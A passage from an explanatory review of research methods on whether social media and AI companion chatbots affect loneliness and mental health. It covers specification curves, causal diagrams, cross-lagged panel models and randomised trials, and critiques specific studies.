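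For comparison, Orben and Przybylski ran the same analysis on other survey items. In the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, the negative association with well-being was 0.86 times as large for eating potatoes as for technology use, and 4.3 times as large for being bullied. In the British survey, wearing glasses had a larger negative association with well-being than technology use did.

The potato comparison spread widely, but it doesn't show that technology is harmless. In the British survey, binge drinking and marijuana, which few people would call harmless to teenagers, had associations about the same size as technology's (1.02 and 1.14 times). In Monitoring the Future, listening to music had an association 33 times as large as technology's. These benchmarks are correlations too, and each has its own confounders.

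The overall medians also conceal large differences between analyses, as the British results show.

| Analyses of the British survey | Median β |
|---|---|
| All | −0.032 |
| Teenagers rated their own well-being | −0.046 |
| Parents rated it | About 0 |
| Social media only | −0.056 |
| Electronic games only | 0.013 |
| Without control variables | −0.068 |
| With control variables | −0.005 |

For parents' ratings, the median β was about zero because positive and negative results cancelled out. But the median share of variation explained was 0.3%, which corresponds to an association of roughly 0.05, positive or negative.

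### The reply from Twenge and Haidt

Twenge, Haidt and their colleagues reproduced the original results, then re-ran the analysis with four changes. They examined social media separately from television and other screens, analysed girls and boys separately, removed control variables that might be consequences of technology use, and gave each well-being scale equal weight. Among girls, the median associations between social media use and mental health were between −0.11 and −0.24, or about 1% to 6% of the variation. These associations were stronger than those for binge drinking and hard drugs.

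Separating the activities makes sense if the question is about social media. *Specification analysis for technology use and teenager well-being* (Semken and Rossell, 2022) independently reanalysed two of the surveys. The odds of suicidal thoughts were 1.88 times as high among teenagers who used electronic devices for at least five hours a day as among those who did not use them. If 15% of non-users had such thoughts, about 25% of the heaviest users would. Heavy television viewing showed no such association, so averaging the two made the link with devices look smaller. But Orben and Przybylski had asked about technology as a whole, and averaging is appropriate for that question.

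There is also good reason to analyse girls and boys separately. A chapter of the World Happiness Report used answers from more than 270,000 students aged 15 and 16 in 47 countries. Girls who used social media for less than an hour a day had the highest life satisfaction, and satisfaction declined with further use. Among boys, this held only in Western Europe and English-speaking countries. If occasional users of AI companions are likewise better off than non-users, but heavy users are worse off, comparing all users with non-users could show no difference.

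The complaint about weighting is only partly right. In *But aren't the links between social media use and depression small?*, Twenge says that parents' ratings supplied 73% of the British data, because Orben and Przybylski counted one parent questionnaire eight times and three teenage ones once each. That figure matches an additional analysis restricted to established questionnaires, but the counts in Orben's chapter imply that the main analysis was split almost evenly, with 10,008 specifications using parents' ratings and 9,996 using teenagers'. Even so, half the results in the main analysis came from parents' ratings, which had a median association of about zero.

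Twenge thinks parents' ratings show little association between technology use and poor well-being because parents don't know how much their children are suffering. Orben suggests that teenagers' ratings may overstate the association because the same person reports both technology use and well-being. Neither explanation fits all of Semken and Rossell's results. Compared with non-users, teenagers who used social media for seven hours or more had 2.72 times the odds of depressive symptoms by their own account, but half the odds of serious difficulties according to their parents. Parents who had just failed to notice would report about the same difficulties in both groups. Reporting the two sets of ratings separately would have been better than arguing about how to weight them.

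The choice of controls is harder to settle. In a commentary on *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, Twenge, Blake, Haidt and colleagues (2020) criticised several controls in a related paper by Orben and Przybylski. If heavy phone use distresses parents and their distress then harms the child, adjusting for parents' distress removes part of the effect. One control, attitudes to school, included a question about feeling unhappy there, which comes close to adjusting for the outcome itself. These objections are fair, but the British controls also included household income and whether the father lived at home, which a teenager's phone use is unlikely to change. Dropping every control would leave confounding from both.

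Orben also found that an earlier analysis of Monitoring the Future by Twenge and colleagues gave a more negative result for social media than about 88% of the alternative analyses.

Part of the dispute is about how to report the same association. Suppose 10% of teenagers are heavy users of social media, and 20% of those heavy users are depressed, compared with 10% of other teenagers. Depression is then twice as common among heavy users, yet heavy use explains only about 0.9% of the variation in depression. *Two common practices that minimize evidence of risks* argues that researchers who report only correlations obscure the risk to heavy users. That is a good reason to publish both figures, though neither shows that social media caused the depression.

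In these surveys, girls who use social media heavily report worse mental health, and the association is larger than the headline figure of 0.4% suggests. Researchers still don't know how much of the association is an effect of social media.

### Choosing controls with a causal diagram

A specification curve can mislead if it includes unsuitable analyses. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) simulated a study of inflammation and depression with a true effect of 0.20. The median estimate across 1,216 specifications, many of which used weak measures or unsuitable controls, was 0.01. A researcher could have justified only 12 of them in advance, about 1% of the total. Leaving out a necessary control can cause the opposite error. In a simulation by Semken and Rossell, the true effect was zero, but averaging analyses that did and did not control for a confounder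 gave an estimate of 0.50.

Del Giudice and Gangestad also object that Orben and Przybylski used thousands of shortened well-being scales. A single question from the 25-item parent questionnaire has an estimated reliability of only 0.14, compared with 0.80 for the full version. The objection is weaker than this comparison suggests, because most of the shortened scales would have contained about a dozen questions if every combination was equally likely. Their reliability would be about 0.67, which would make an association roughly a tenth smaller than with the full questionnaire.

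A causal diagram helps researchers decide which variables to control for. They draw an arrow from each cause to its effects, using earlier evidence where they have it. Researchers should adjust for confounders, which affect both companion use and loneliness. A mediator lies on the path from companion use to loneliness, so adjusting for it would remove part of the total effect. A collider is affected by both companion use and loneliness, and adjusting for it can create an association between them where there was none.

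| Variable | Likely role | Adjust when estimating the total effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Confounder | Yes |
| Close friends before first using a companion | Confounder | Yes |
| Close friends now | Mediator, confounder or both | Not in the main analysis |
| Minutes spent with the companion | Part of the exposure | No |
| Joining an online group for lonely chatbot users | Collider | No |

In the Character.AI survey, the gap between companionship users and others was 0.48 in a model that held intensity constant. It was 0.28 and 0.22 in two models that left intensity out, although they also differed in other ways. If wanting company leads people to chat more, intensity is partly a consequence of the motive, and the smaller figures are closer to the total difference. Network size is ambiguous too, since having few friends could lead someone to use a companion or result from using one. Researchers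 can't determine the causal direction by checking which model fits best, because models that assume opposite directions can fit the same data equally well.

### What to fix before seeing the data

Researchers can preregister a study by publishing a dated analysis plan before they see the results. Orben points out that this is less convincing for public surveys, because researchers can't prove they haven't already looked at the data. It is more convincing when researchers studying AI companions collect their own data. Those who use existing data could explore one random half, publish a plan, and then run the planned analysis on the other half.

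For a survey of companion use and loneliness, the plan might specify:

- One primary outcome, such as the average score on a complete loneliness scale. Time spent with other people would be a second outcome with its own result.
- One main comparison, such as people who talk to a chatbot for company at least weekly against people who never do. The team would also publish the average for every level of use, in case the relationship is curved.
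- Two or three subgroups with a reason for each, such as teenage girls and people who had few friends before they tried a companion. With 20 independent subgroups and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold is 64%.
- The causal diagram, the controls that follow from it, and the smallest effect that would matter.

A specification curve can then cover the choices that are arbitrary, such as where to cut off implausible reports of daily use. Preregistration stops researchers from changing the plan to suit the results, but the plan itself can still be flawed. For example, a team could preregister an adjustment for current friendships that removes the effect the team was looking for.

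Opponents are the most likely to spot such a mistake, so they should help write the plan. Haidt, Rausch and Twenge have partly involved their critics through *Social Media and Mental Health*, an online literature review that other researchers can ask to comment on. But the three curate it themselves, and it is not an analysis that both sides have agreed on.

In a joint study of companions, a researcher who expects harm and one who doubts it would each write down a prediction and say what result would change their mind. An outsider would then run the agreed code. If one researcher thought companions cause people to lose friends and the other thought people with few friends seek out companions, they would run an analysis based on each view and report the results separately. They could also agree to ask new users about their friendships at sign-up, before the companion can affect them.

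## Following the same people over time

In a panel study, researchers survey the same people repeatedly, so they can see whether people's loneliness came before or after their companion use, which a one-time survey cannot show. They can also compare each person with themselves at different times.

### A usual level and a deviation from it

Researchers can split any score from a panel into three parts:

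score = average for that wave + person's usual distance from the average + deviation on that occasion

Suppose the average loneliness score is 44 in every wave. Grace usually scores 50, so her usual distance from the average is +6. In a month when she scores 48, her deviation is −2, because 44 + 6 − 2 = 48. Here are Grace and two other people from the same panel:

| | Usual hours a week with a companion | Usual loneliness | Loneliness in a month with 2 hours less a week | Loneliness in a month with 2 hours more a week |
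|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 2 | 38 | 40 | 36 |
| Tom | 6 | 44 | 46 | 42 |
| Grace | 10 | 50 | 52 | 48 |

Among the three people, those who usually spend more time with a companion are lonelier, by 1.5 points for each extra weekly hour. But each person is less lonely in months when they use it more, by 1 point for each extra hour. A researcher who put the six monthly scores into a single regression would find that loneliness rises by 0.8 points per hour, which matches neither the differences between people nor the changes within them.

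*Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) gives a real example of the same reversal. Intense exercise can trigger a heart attack in some people, although people who exercise regularly have fewer heart attacks.

### Cross-lagged models

To find out which of two things comes first, psychologists usually fit a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each variable from the earlier values of both:

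loneliness now = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier use + error

use now = c × earlier use + d × earlier loneliness + error

The cross-lagged coefficients are b and d. If b is positive and d is about zero, researchers tend to conclude that companion use leads to loneliness and not the reverse. Usami cites a review of 270 articles in which more than 90% of the models for such two-way relationships were of this type.

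Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that the model can produce spurious results when people have stable differences. Suppose that half of the variation in loneliness is stable, that the same is true of companion use, and that the rest is random from wave to wave. The stable parts correlate at 0.6, perhaps because shy people are both lonelier and keener on chatbots, but neither variable affects the other. Each variable then correlates at 0.5 with itself one wave later and at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 with the other variable. The model gives

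b = (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.16

and the same value for d. A researcher would conclude that loneliness and companion use feed each other. The error arises because a single loneliness score is an imperfect guide to how lonely someone usually is, and their companion use supplies some of the missing information. With 1,000 participants, the false effect would be nearly six standard errors from zero, so a larger sample would only make the researcher more confident in it.

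In simulations reported in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, Lucas (2023) found that the model is very likely to produce false effects under realistic assumptions. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* reports a test of the model on randomly chosen pairs of correlated variables from a large longitudinal study. The model provided evidence for causal effects in almost every case.

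Hamaker and her co-authors proposed adding a random intercept for each variable to represent the person's usual level. The two equations then apply only to deviations from that level. In the example, b and d would both be zero. As *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* explains, this adjusts for every stable difference between people that has a constant influence, including differences that nobody measured. The model needs at least three waves, according to *Re-examining the pain–depression vicious cycle in knee osteoarthritis*, a medical study that used it.

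Some researchers think random intercepts remove too much. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* is a reply to Lucas, and Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, reports the argument that many psychological theories are about long-lasting differences. This is a serious concern for research on companions. If a woman started using one in 2023, lost touch with her friends and was still lonely throughout a panel that ran from 2026 to 2028, the random intercept would absorb her loneliness as part of her usual level. A model without random intercepts would keep it, but would also keep every other lasting difference between her and non-users. Neither model can make up for the lack of data from before she started.

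### Time lags, changing circumstances and low power

A panel can miss an effect if the gap between waves is wrong. Suppose a month of heavy companion use leaves someone 0.20 SD lonelier, and the effect then halves every month. Three months after the heavy use ends, the effect is 0.025 SD, and after eleven months it is about 0.0001 SD, so a yearly survey would find nothing. A daily survey would miss friendships that lapse over two years. Researchers should choose the gap according to how quickly they expect the effect to appear and fade, and ideally use more than one gap.

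Random intercepts also don't adjust for circumstances that change during the study, such as losing a job. Even a stable trait can bias the results if its influence changes. If shyness affects loneliness more at 14 than at 11, shy children will drift away from their usual level of loneliness as they grow up.

The other difficulty is statistical power, because most of the variation in many psychological traits is between people. In *Longitudinal associations between parent–child attachment and prosocial behaviour*, a study of adolescents, stable differences between people made up 64.5% to 70.9% of the variation in each of four traits, which left only about a third for the within-person analysis.

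Much of that third may be random error. If a sixth of the total variation in a loneliness scale is random error, the scale is fairly reliable, at 0.83. But all of that error falls in the deviations, so if they account for a third of the total variation, half of that third is error. If the measure of companion use has the same problem, the observed within-person association will be roughly half its true size. Detecting a true coefficient of 0.07 would take about 1,600 people with perfect measures and about 6,400 with these. According to *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year*, the random-intercept model can also be unstable in small samples with fewer than four waves.

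### Two large panels on social media

Two recent panel studies of social media used random intercepts and reached different conclusions. *How Do Social Media Use, Gaming Frequency, and Internalising Symptoms Influence Each Other* (Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025) followed pupils in Greater Manchester. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) used data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, a long-running US panel.

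| | Manchester | ABCD |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 25,629 pupils | 11,876 children at 21 sites |
| Average age at the first wave | 12 years 7 months | 9.9 years |
| Yearly waves | Three, 2021 to 2023 | Four, between 2016 and 2022 |
| Who reported symptoms | The pupils | Parents or other caregivers |
| Symptoms a year after using social media more than usual | No detectable change | Higher in two of the three intervals |

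The Manchester team found no later harm from either social media or gaming, for girls or for boys. Separating active from passive social media use made no difference. The researchers write in PsyPost's *New large study finds little evidence that social media and gaming cause poor mental health in teens* that the supposed link with later symptoms "largely vanished" once they compared each pupil with themselves over time.

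In the ABCD data, unusually high use at the first wave did not clearly predict depressive symptoms a year later (coefficient 0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.09). Over the next two intervals, the coefficients were 0.07 and 0.09, both statistically significant. Symptoms did not predict later use in any interval. Nagata and colleagues call the two significant effects medium, following guidelines for cross-lagged coefficients in which 0.03 is small and 0.12 is large.

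The direction of these results is easier to trust than their size. The confidence intervals for the effects of social media are four to six times as wide as those for the corresponding effects of depression. That would be odd if all the coefficients were on the same standardised scale, so some may be in the original units. If so, the guidelines would not apply to them.

Age may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Average social media use among the ABCD children rose from 7 minutes a day at the first wave to 73 minutes at the last, so many were using it regularly for the first time. Most of the Manchester pupils had probably passed that stage. If the harm comes from starting to use social media, the ABCD study could detect it, while the Manchester model would have counted it as part of the pupils' usual levels.

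The pandemic may also have contributed, because the later ABCD waves overlapped with it. A child whose school had closed might spend more time online and become more depressed over the following year. The Manchester survey began in autumn 2021, after the longest closures.

Two other differences between the studies explain the results less convincingly. The ABCD researchers changed how they measured use, from broad categories in the first two waves to hours in the last two, but the strongest association, 0.09, was between use in the third wave and symptoms in the fourth, after the change. They also relied on caregivers' ratings, which does not obviously explain the positive result, since parents' ratings usually show a weaker link with social media than teenagers' own.

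Most other within-person panels are closer to the Manchester result. Nagata and colleagues describe an Australian study from 2013 to 2015 that found no effect in either direction. In a Dutch study from 2016 to 2018, problematic use predicted worse mental health a year later, but the intensity of use did not. Puukko, Hietajärvi and colleagues (2020), in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms*, followed 2,891 Finnish adolescents over five waves and found that depression predicted slightly more active use later, but active use did not predict later depression.

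Studies that compare different people are more likely to find harm. Birkbeck's *Heavy social media use in early adolescence associated with later depression and anxiety* reports that, in a panel of more than 2,300 pupils, those who spent over three hours a day on social networks at the start of secondary school were more likely to have symptoms two years later. Heavy users may have differed from the others in lasting ways, and random intercepts would have removed those differences. Imperial College London's *Children's extended social media use linked to increased depression and anxiety* notes that the data are from 2014 to 2018 and that platforms have changed greatly since.

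On balance, the within-person evidence suggests that spending more time on social media has little effect on teenagers' depression a year later. Children who are just starting to use it may be an exception, but the evidence for that comes mainly from one study. Total time may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* (2026) found that symptoms rose among early adolescents who reacted badly to comparing themselves with people who seemed better off, whereas social media use did not predict a rise. A panel study of AI companions could ask people how they feel after a conversation, as well as how long it lasted.

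### One panel, two measures of loneliness

The best panel study of chatbots and loneliness so far is Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). They surveyed adults in the UK, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey, but only 979 completed all four. In each wave, 26% to 30% had used chatbots socially, for example for regular conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions.

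Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated from others people had felt during the past four months, and with a broader measure of social connection. Their answer to whether chatbots make people lonelier depended on which measure they analysed.

| Measure | Did feeling disconnected predict more chatbot use four months later? | Did more chatbot use predict feeling more disconnected four months later? |
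|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation, one question | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection, broader measure | Yes | No |

If the study had used only the single question, its main finding would have been that chatbot use and loneliness reinforce each other. The broader measure alone would have shown that disconnected people turn to chatbots, with no sign of harm.

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use would be unlikely to change. This is plausible, because someone can feel cut off for a few months without changing their view of whether they have close relationships. If Dunn is right, both results are correct, and chatbots affect how people have felt lately more than how connected they believe they are.

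The single-question result could also be a chance finding. The analyses were exploratory, and with two independent tests for harm there is about a 10% chance of at least one significant result when there is no effect. Folk and Dunn urge caution. A significant result on only one of the two measures also does not prove that the two effects differ. Suppose the coefficients were 0.06 and 0.03, each with a margin of error of 0.05. Only the first would be significant, but the difference of 0.03 would have a margin of about 0.07, so it would not be significant. Researchers would have to test that difference directly to claim that chatbots affect isolation but not connection.

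Folk and Dunn checked for one obvious confounder by asking about breakups, moves and other major events. People felt less connected after a breakup but did not use chatbots more, so breakups are unlikely to explain the link. Smaller events, such as a quarrel or a friend's new job, could still explain it.

Hu's panel study of Chinese vocational students used a different model, the ordinary cross-lagged model, and found a benefit. Each extra point of perceived support from chatbots went with a loneliness score 0.071 points lower at the next wave, or about 0.9 points lower for a student one SD higher in support. There was also a small indirect path in the opposite direction, in which students who felt supported became more socially anxious and then lonelier. With this model, both estimates may partly reflect lasting differences between students. Hu also measured how supported students felt rather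 than how much they used chatbots, and people who get little from a chatbot may use it a lot.

### Does less time with people explain the harm?

*Living with AI Companions*, a paper from September 2026, makes a stronger claim about how companions cause harm. Its abstract states that sustained use was associated with lower well-being and that this was "mainly explained by lower in-person social interaction". The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. With only two waves, they could not use random intercepts, so they adjusted for each person's well-being in the first survey.

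People who used chatbots more intensively at follow-up had slightly lower well-being than their earlier answers predicted, by 0.08 SD for each SD of intensity. They also spent less time with other people in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). The association that runs through in-person time is the product of these two figures:

−0.17 × 0.14 = −0.024

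After accounting for in-person time, the remaining association was −0.06, so in-person time explains 0.024 of the 0.084, or about 28%. The same calculation gives about 30% for companionship use and 31% for self-disclosure. These shares are imprecise, but they don't support the word "mainly".

The researchers seem to have relied on statistical significance. The association of −0.08 was significant (p = 0.025) and the remaining −0.06 was not (p = 0.074), but the association had shrunk by only about a quarter. When they left out the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, the remaining associations for intensity and self-disclosure were significant, so the explanation was incomplete even by that standard.

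A bigger problem is that the researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, which also supplied the analysis's measures of chatbot use and well-being, so they can't show that anyone's time with people fell. Someone who became depressed in the spring might have stopped going out and started using the chatbot more, which would produce the same correlations. So would losing a job, because the question counted time with co-workers.

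Chatbot use in the first survey, which came before the outcome, had no significant direct association with later well-being (−0.03). The researchers also simulated use between the two surveys by averaging the first and second answers with different weights and adding noise. The association between simulated use and later well-being was always negative, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier answer. We would expect this pattern if unhappiness affects current use, but also if companions have a short-lived effect.

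Drop-out also makes the averages misleading. Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but the first figure includes everyone and the second only those who returned, who had lower well-being to begin with. More intensive users were also less likely to return. The team applied a statistical correction for drop-out, which helps only as far as its assumptions hold.

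The paper is reasonable evidence that people who keep using Character.AI heavily are doing slightly worse than their earlier well-being would predict. The idea that companions displace friends remains plausible, but testing it would require measuring in-person time in at least three waves.

### Why population trends and panels can disagree

Twenge and Haidt's case that technology harmed a generation begins with cohort comparisons of teenagers with those who were the same age in earlier years. Many of their critics rely on panels, which follow the same people over time. The two designs measure different things, though each side sometimes treats its own results as a refutation of the other's.

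A cohort comparison can detect a change that affects the whole population, but not its cause. For example, the Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people wore recorders that sampled their speech. From 2005 to 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year, or 28% over the whole period. This decline happened before today's AI companions existed. Researchers who began a study in 2023 and found people talking less might easily have blamed chatbots for a trend already under way.

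A within-person model removes such shared changes because it subtracts the average for each wave. In the ABCD study, the average depression score rose from 1.27 to 1.69, or about 0.2 SD, while average social media use rose tenfold. Removing these increases is sensible, since the children were also growing older and living through a pandemic. But if social media caused part of the rise in depression by changing life for every child, including those who never used it, the estimates would leave that part out.

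Suppose half the pupils in a school start spending their evenings with AI companions and stop arranging to meet. Everyone becomes 3 points lonelier, including the other half, who now have fewer people to meet. Because loneliness rose equally in both groups, the within-person estimate is zero, even though the true effect on the school is 3 points. *Living with AI Companions* raises this possibility, but a panel made up only of users cannot measure it.

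Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* quotes two of the Manchester researchers as writing that a ban for under-16s is "unlikely to have an effect" on teenagers' long-term mental health. Platformer rightly objects that this goes beyond their data. The study compared pupils who used social media more than usual with pupils who did not, while nearly everyone around them kept using it. A ban would change use for a whole friendship group at once, which could have a larger effect, a smaller one or none.

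The table shows what each design would find in five situations, assuming that the samples are comparable and large enough.

| What is happening | Average loneliness over the years | Within-person association with companion use |
|---|---|---|
| Companions make only their users lonelier | Rises | Positive |
| The same, but something else makes everyone less lonely | Could stay level | Positive |
| Companions make users and non-users equally lonely | Rises | None |
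| Higher rents make everyone lonelier | Rises | None |
| Lonely people choose companions, which have no effect | Stays level | None |

A null result in one design therefore doesn't refute a positive result in the other. A panel that found no association could not rule out the third situation, and a flat trend could not rule out the second. The third and fourth situations have the same entries in both columns, so even a study that used both designs could not distinguish a spillover that reaches everybody from an unrelated cause.

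### Designing a panel on companions

A rotating panel combines some of the advantages of both designs. Researchers might question 6,000 people a year, keep each person for four years and replace a quarter of the sample annually. The four waves would support a within-person analysis, and the 1,500 new people each year would keep the sample up to date. Comparing the new people's answers with those of people who had been in the panel longer would show whether answering the same questions repeatedly had changed the responses.

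The sample should include people who have never used a companion, because some will start. If use rose from 10% to 20% while a group of 6,000 was in the panel, at least 600 of them would become users, and researchers would have records of their loneliness and friendships from before they started. Researchers would learn more about lasting effects from those 600 than from several thousand established users.

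To capture effects that fade quickly, a random part of the sample could keep a time diary for two weeks each year and rate their loneliness every evening. Comparing the diaries with the yearly answers would show whether people who feel less lonely on days when they use a companion are more or less lonely the following year.

Participants could also invite a close friend or flatmate to join the study. If the friends of people who start using a companion become lonelier without using one themselves, that would be some of the first direct evidence of a spillover. It would not be conclusive, because friends share circumstances. If their football team folds, for example, both may become lonelier and one may download Replika as a result.

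## Randomised trials of companion use

A randomised trial assigns people by chance to use a companion or not, so people who are shy or recently divorced are no more likely to end up in one group than in the other. Researchers don't have to measure such differences, or even think of them. The groups will still differ a little by chance, but researchers can calculate how large the gaps are likely to be. With 500 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap in average loneliness of more than 0.12 standard deviations only about one time in 20.

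The result also depends on what the comparison group does. Researchers can compare a companion with no companion, with another activity or with a human partner, or they can compare two chatbot designs.

### Companions against other ways to spend the time

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) made several of these comparisons in one experiment. They asked online workers to each spend 15 minutes on one activity and measured their loneliness just before and after.

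| Activity | People analysed | Change in loneliness | How much further loneliness fell with the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | −6.8 points | |
| Chatting with a stranger | 46 | −7.1 points | About the same |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | −3.1 points | 3.7 points |
| Doing nothing, alone | 58 | +4.9 points | 11.7 points |

The companion looks most effective when compared with doing nothing, partly because sitting alone for 15 minutes made people lonelier. The team concluded that the companion worked and YouTube did not, because the fall in loneliness after YouTube was not statistically significant. But based on the published figures, the companion's 3.7-point advantage over YouTube has a margin of error of about 4.7 points, so the two may have worked equally well. The comparison with a stranger is even less precise, and it was not fully random, because people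 who waited more than a minute for a human partner went into another group.

The team also ran a week-long trial in which one group talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day and another only answered surveys. Throughout the week, loneliness fell after the conversations. De Freitas's later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, notes that these benefits did not build up from one session to the next. If the relief wears off within hours, a survey about the past two weeks might hardly register it.

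A longer trial tested whether a chatbot could replace a new acquaintance. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a fellow student, text a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Sam did improve students' mood more than journaling did.

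Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words doesn't explain the result. But the human partners had other advantages. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that students met them briefly in person before texting, and that a third of the students in this group exchanged contact details at the end. Students in this group had also gained someone they might see on campus. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, and the result may not apply to a housebound 80-year-old who has no fellow students to text.

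In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a commercial companion, or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, a measure that covers belonging and satisfaction with relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale), but the gap had disappeared by day 21.

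With about 78 people in each group, a simple comparison of final scores would reliably detect only differences of 0.45 SD or more. A very large effect of Replika is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed an effect on users of 0.20 SD.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported more benefit to their relationships with family and friends. This part of the study was not randomised, so people who were enjoying Replika may have rated everything about it more generously, including how humanlike it seemed.

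Other trials with a control group have produced conflicting results. De Freitas's review describes a six-week trial in which students who used a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely than students who received nothing, and felt more connected to their university. In the French experiment mentioned at the start, the effect on loneliness was the opposite. The difference could come from the products, the participants or chance. There is no good reason yet to treat either result as the effect of companions in general.

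### Comparing one chatbot design with another

Some of the largest trials assigned people to different versions of a chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial than at the start, but they also socialised less. Since everyone used a chatbot, we can't tell whether either change would have happened without one.

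The best-known finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after adjustment for how lonely or sociable they were at the start. But the researchers did not randomise how long people talked. They asked for at least five minutes a day, so anyone who talked for 20 minutes chose to, perhaps because of a break-up during the trial that also made them lonelier.

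In the March 2025 version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report that voice users were slightly less lonely than text users after adjusting for time spent, with coefficients of −0.03 and −0.04 for the two voices. But the assignment itself affected time spent, which averaged 4.4 minutes a day for text and 6.2 for the expressive voice. The adjustment therefore compares a typical user of the expressive voice, who talked for about six minutes, with an unusually keen text user who typed for as long. If keen users tend to be lonelier, this would make text look worse even if the voice had no effect. The trial thus gives no clear evidence that either voice reduced loneliness.

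Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of a chatbot, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user. After four weeks, people with the friendlier versions were more attached to the chatbot and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their scores for social health, which combined loneliness and contact with other people, were 0.04 SD better than those of people with the colder versions, with a plausible range from 0.02 SD worse to 0.10 SD better.

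This null result is much more informative than the one for Replika, because it rules out all but small effects of friendliness over four weeks. Using any chatbot could still have a larger effect that is the same for every version.

Kirk and colleagues also randomised the topic of conversation. People who discussed their feelings finished with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who discussed politics. Talking to a chatbot about feelings may do harm, or talking to one about politics may do some good. The researchers lean towards the second explanation, because only the politics group did better than a comparison group of 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot once. But people were not randomly assigned to that comparison group, so this evidence is weaker than the rest of the trial.

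Flattery is another feature that companies can change. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 US adults to discuss personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to use no chatbot, for three weeks. People with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, a difference of 0.20 SD), but spent as much time with others. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose topics on which flattery could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

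Participants in this trial did not know which style of chatbot they had, so they could not adjust their answers to fit what they thought the researchers expected of it. Researchers can't hide from people whether they are using a chatbot at all. Comparing use with non-use matters most for measuring a population effect, but it is also the comparison that is hardest to protect from participants' expectations.

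### Paying people to stop

Zhao and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The p-value of 0.028 implies a plausible range of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the effect could be trivial or about as large as the user effect assumed in earlier examples. Mood and general well-being did not change detectably.

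In the one-day group, 74% of people completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group. The higher dropout rate could have created part of the difference in loneliness. If loneliness had fallen by 0.5 SD more among the extra dropouts than among those who stayed, their absence would make the one-day group look about 0.07 SD too lonely. A 0.5 SD gap is unlikely, and the team got similar results when it reweighted the data to allow for dropouts.

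The design comes from research on social media. Hunt Allcott and his colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018 and found that well-being improved by about 0.09 SD. In a much larger trial before the 2020 US election, people who left for six weeks reported a better emotional state than people who left for one week, by 0.06 SD for Facebook and 0.04 SD for Instagram. These effects are well below the 0.22 SD that Haidt and Rausch drew from trials in which people cut down on social media. The larger trials are probably the better guide, because small trials that find no effect are less likely to be published.

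Researchers also disagree about which trials should be averaged together. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 social media experiments and found no reliable effect on mental health. Rausch and Haidt objected that he had mixed very short breaks with breaks of several weeks. Heavy users may feel restless and cut off for the first few days, so a trial of a one-day break might measure withdrawal instead of the effect of living without the app.

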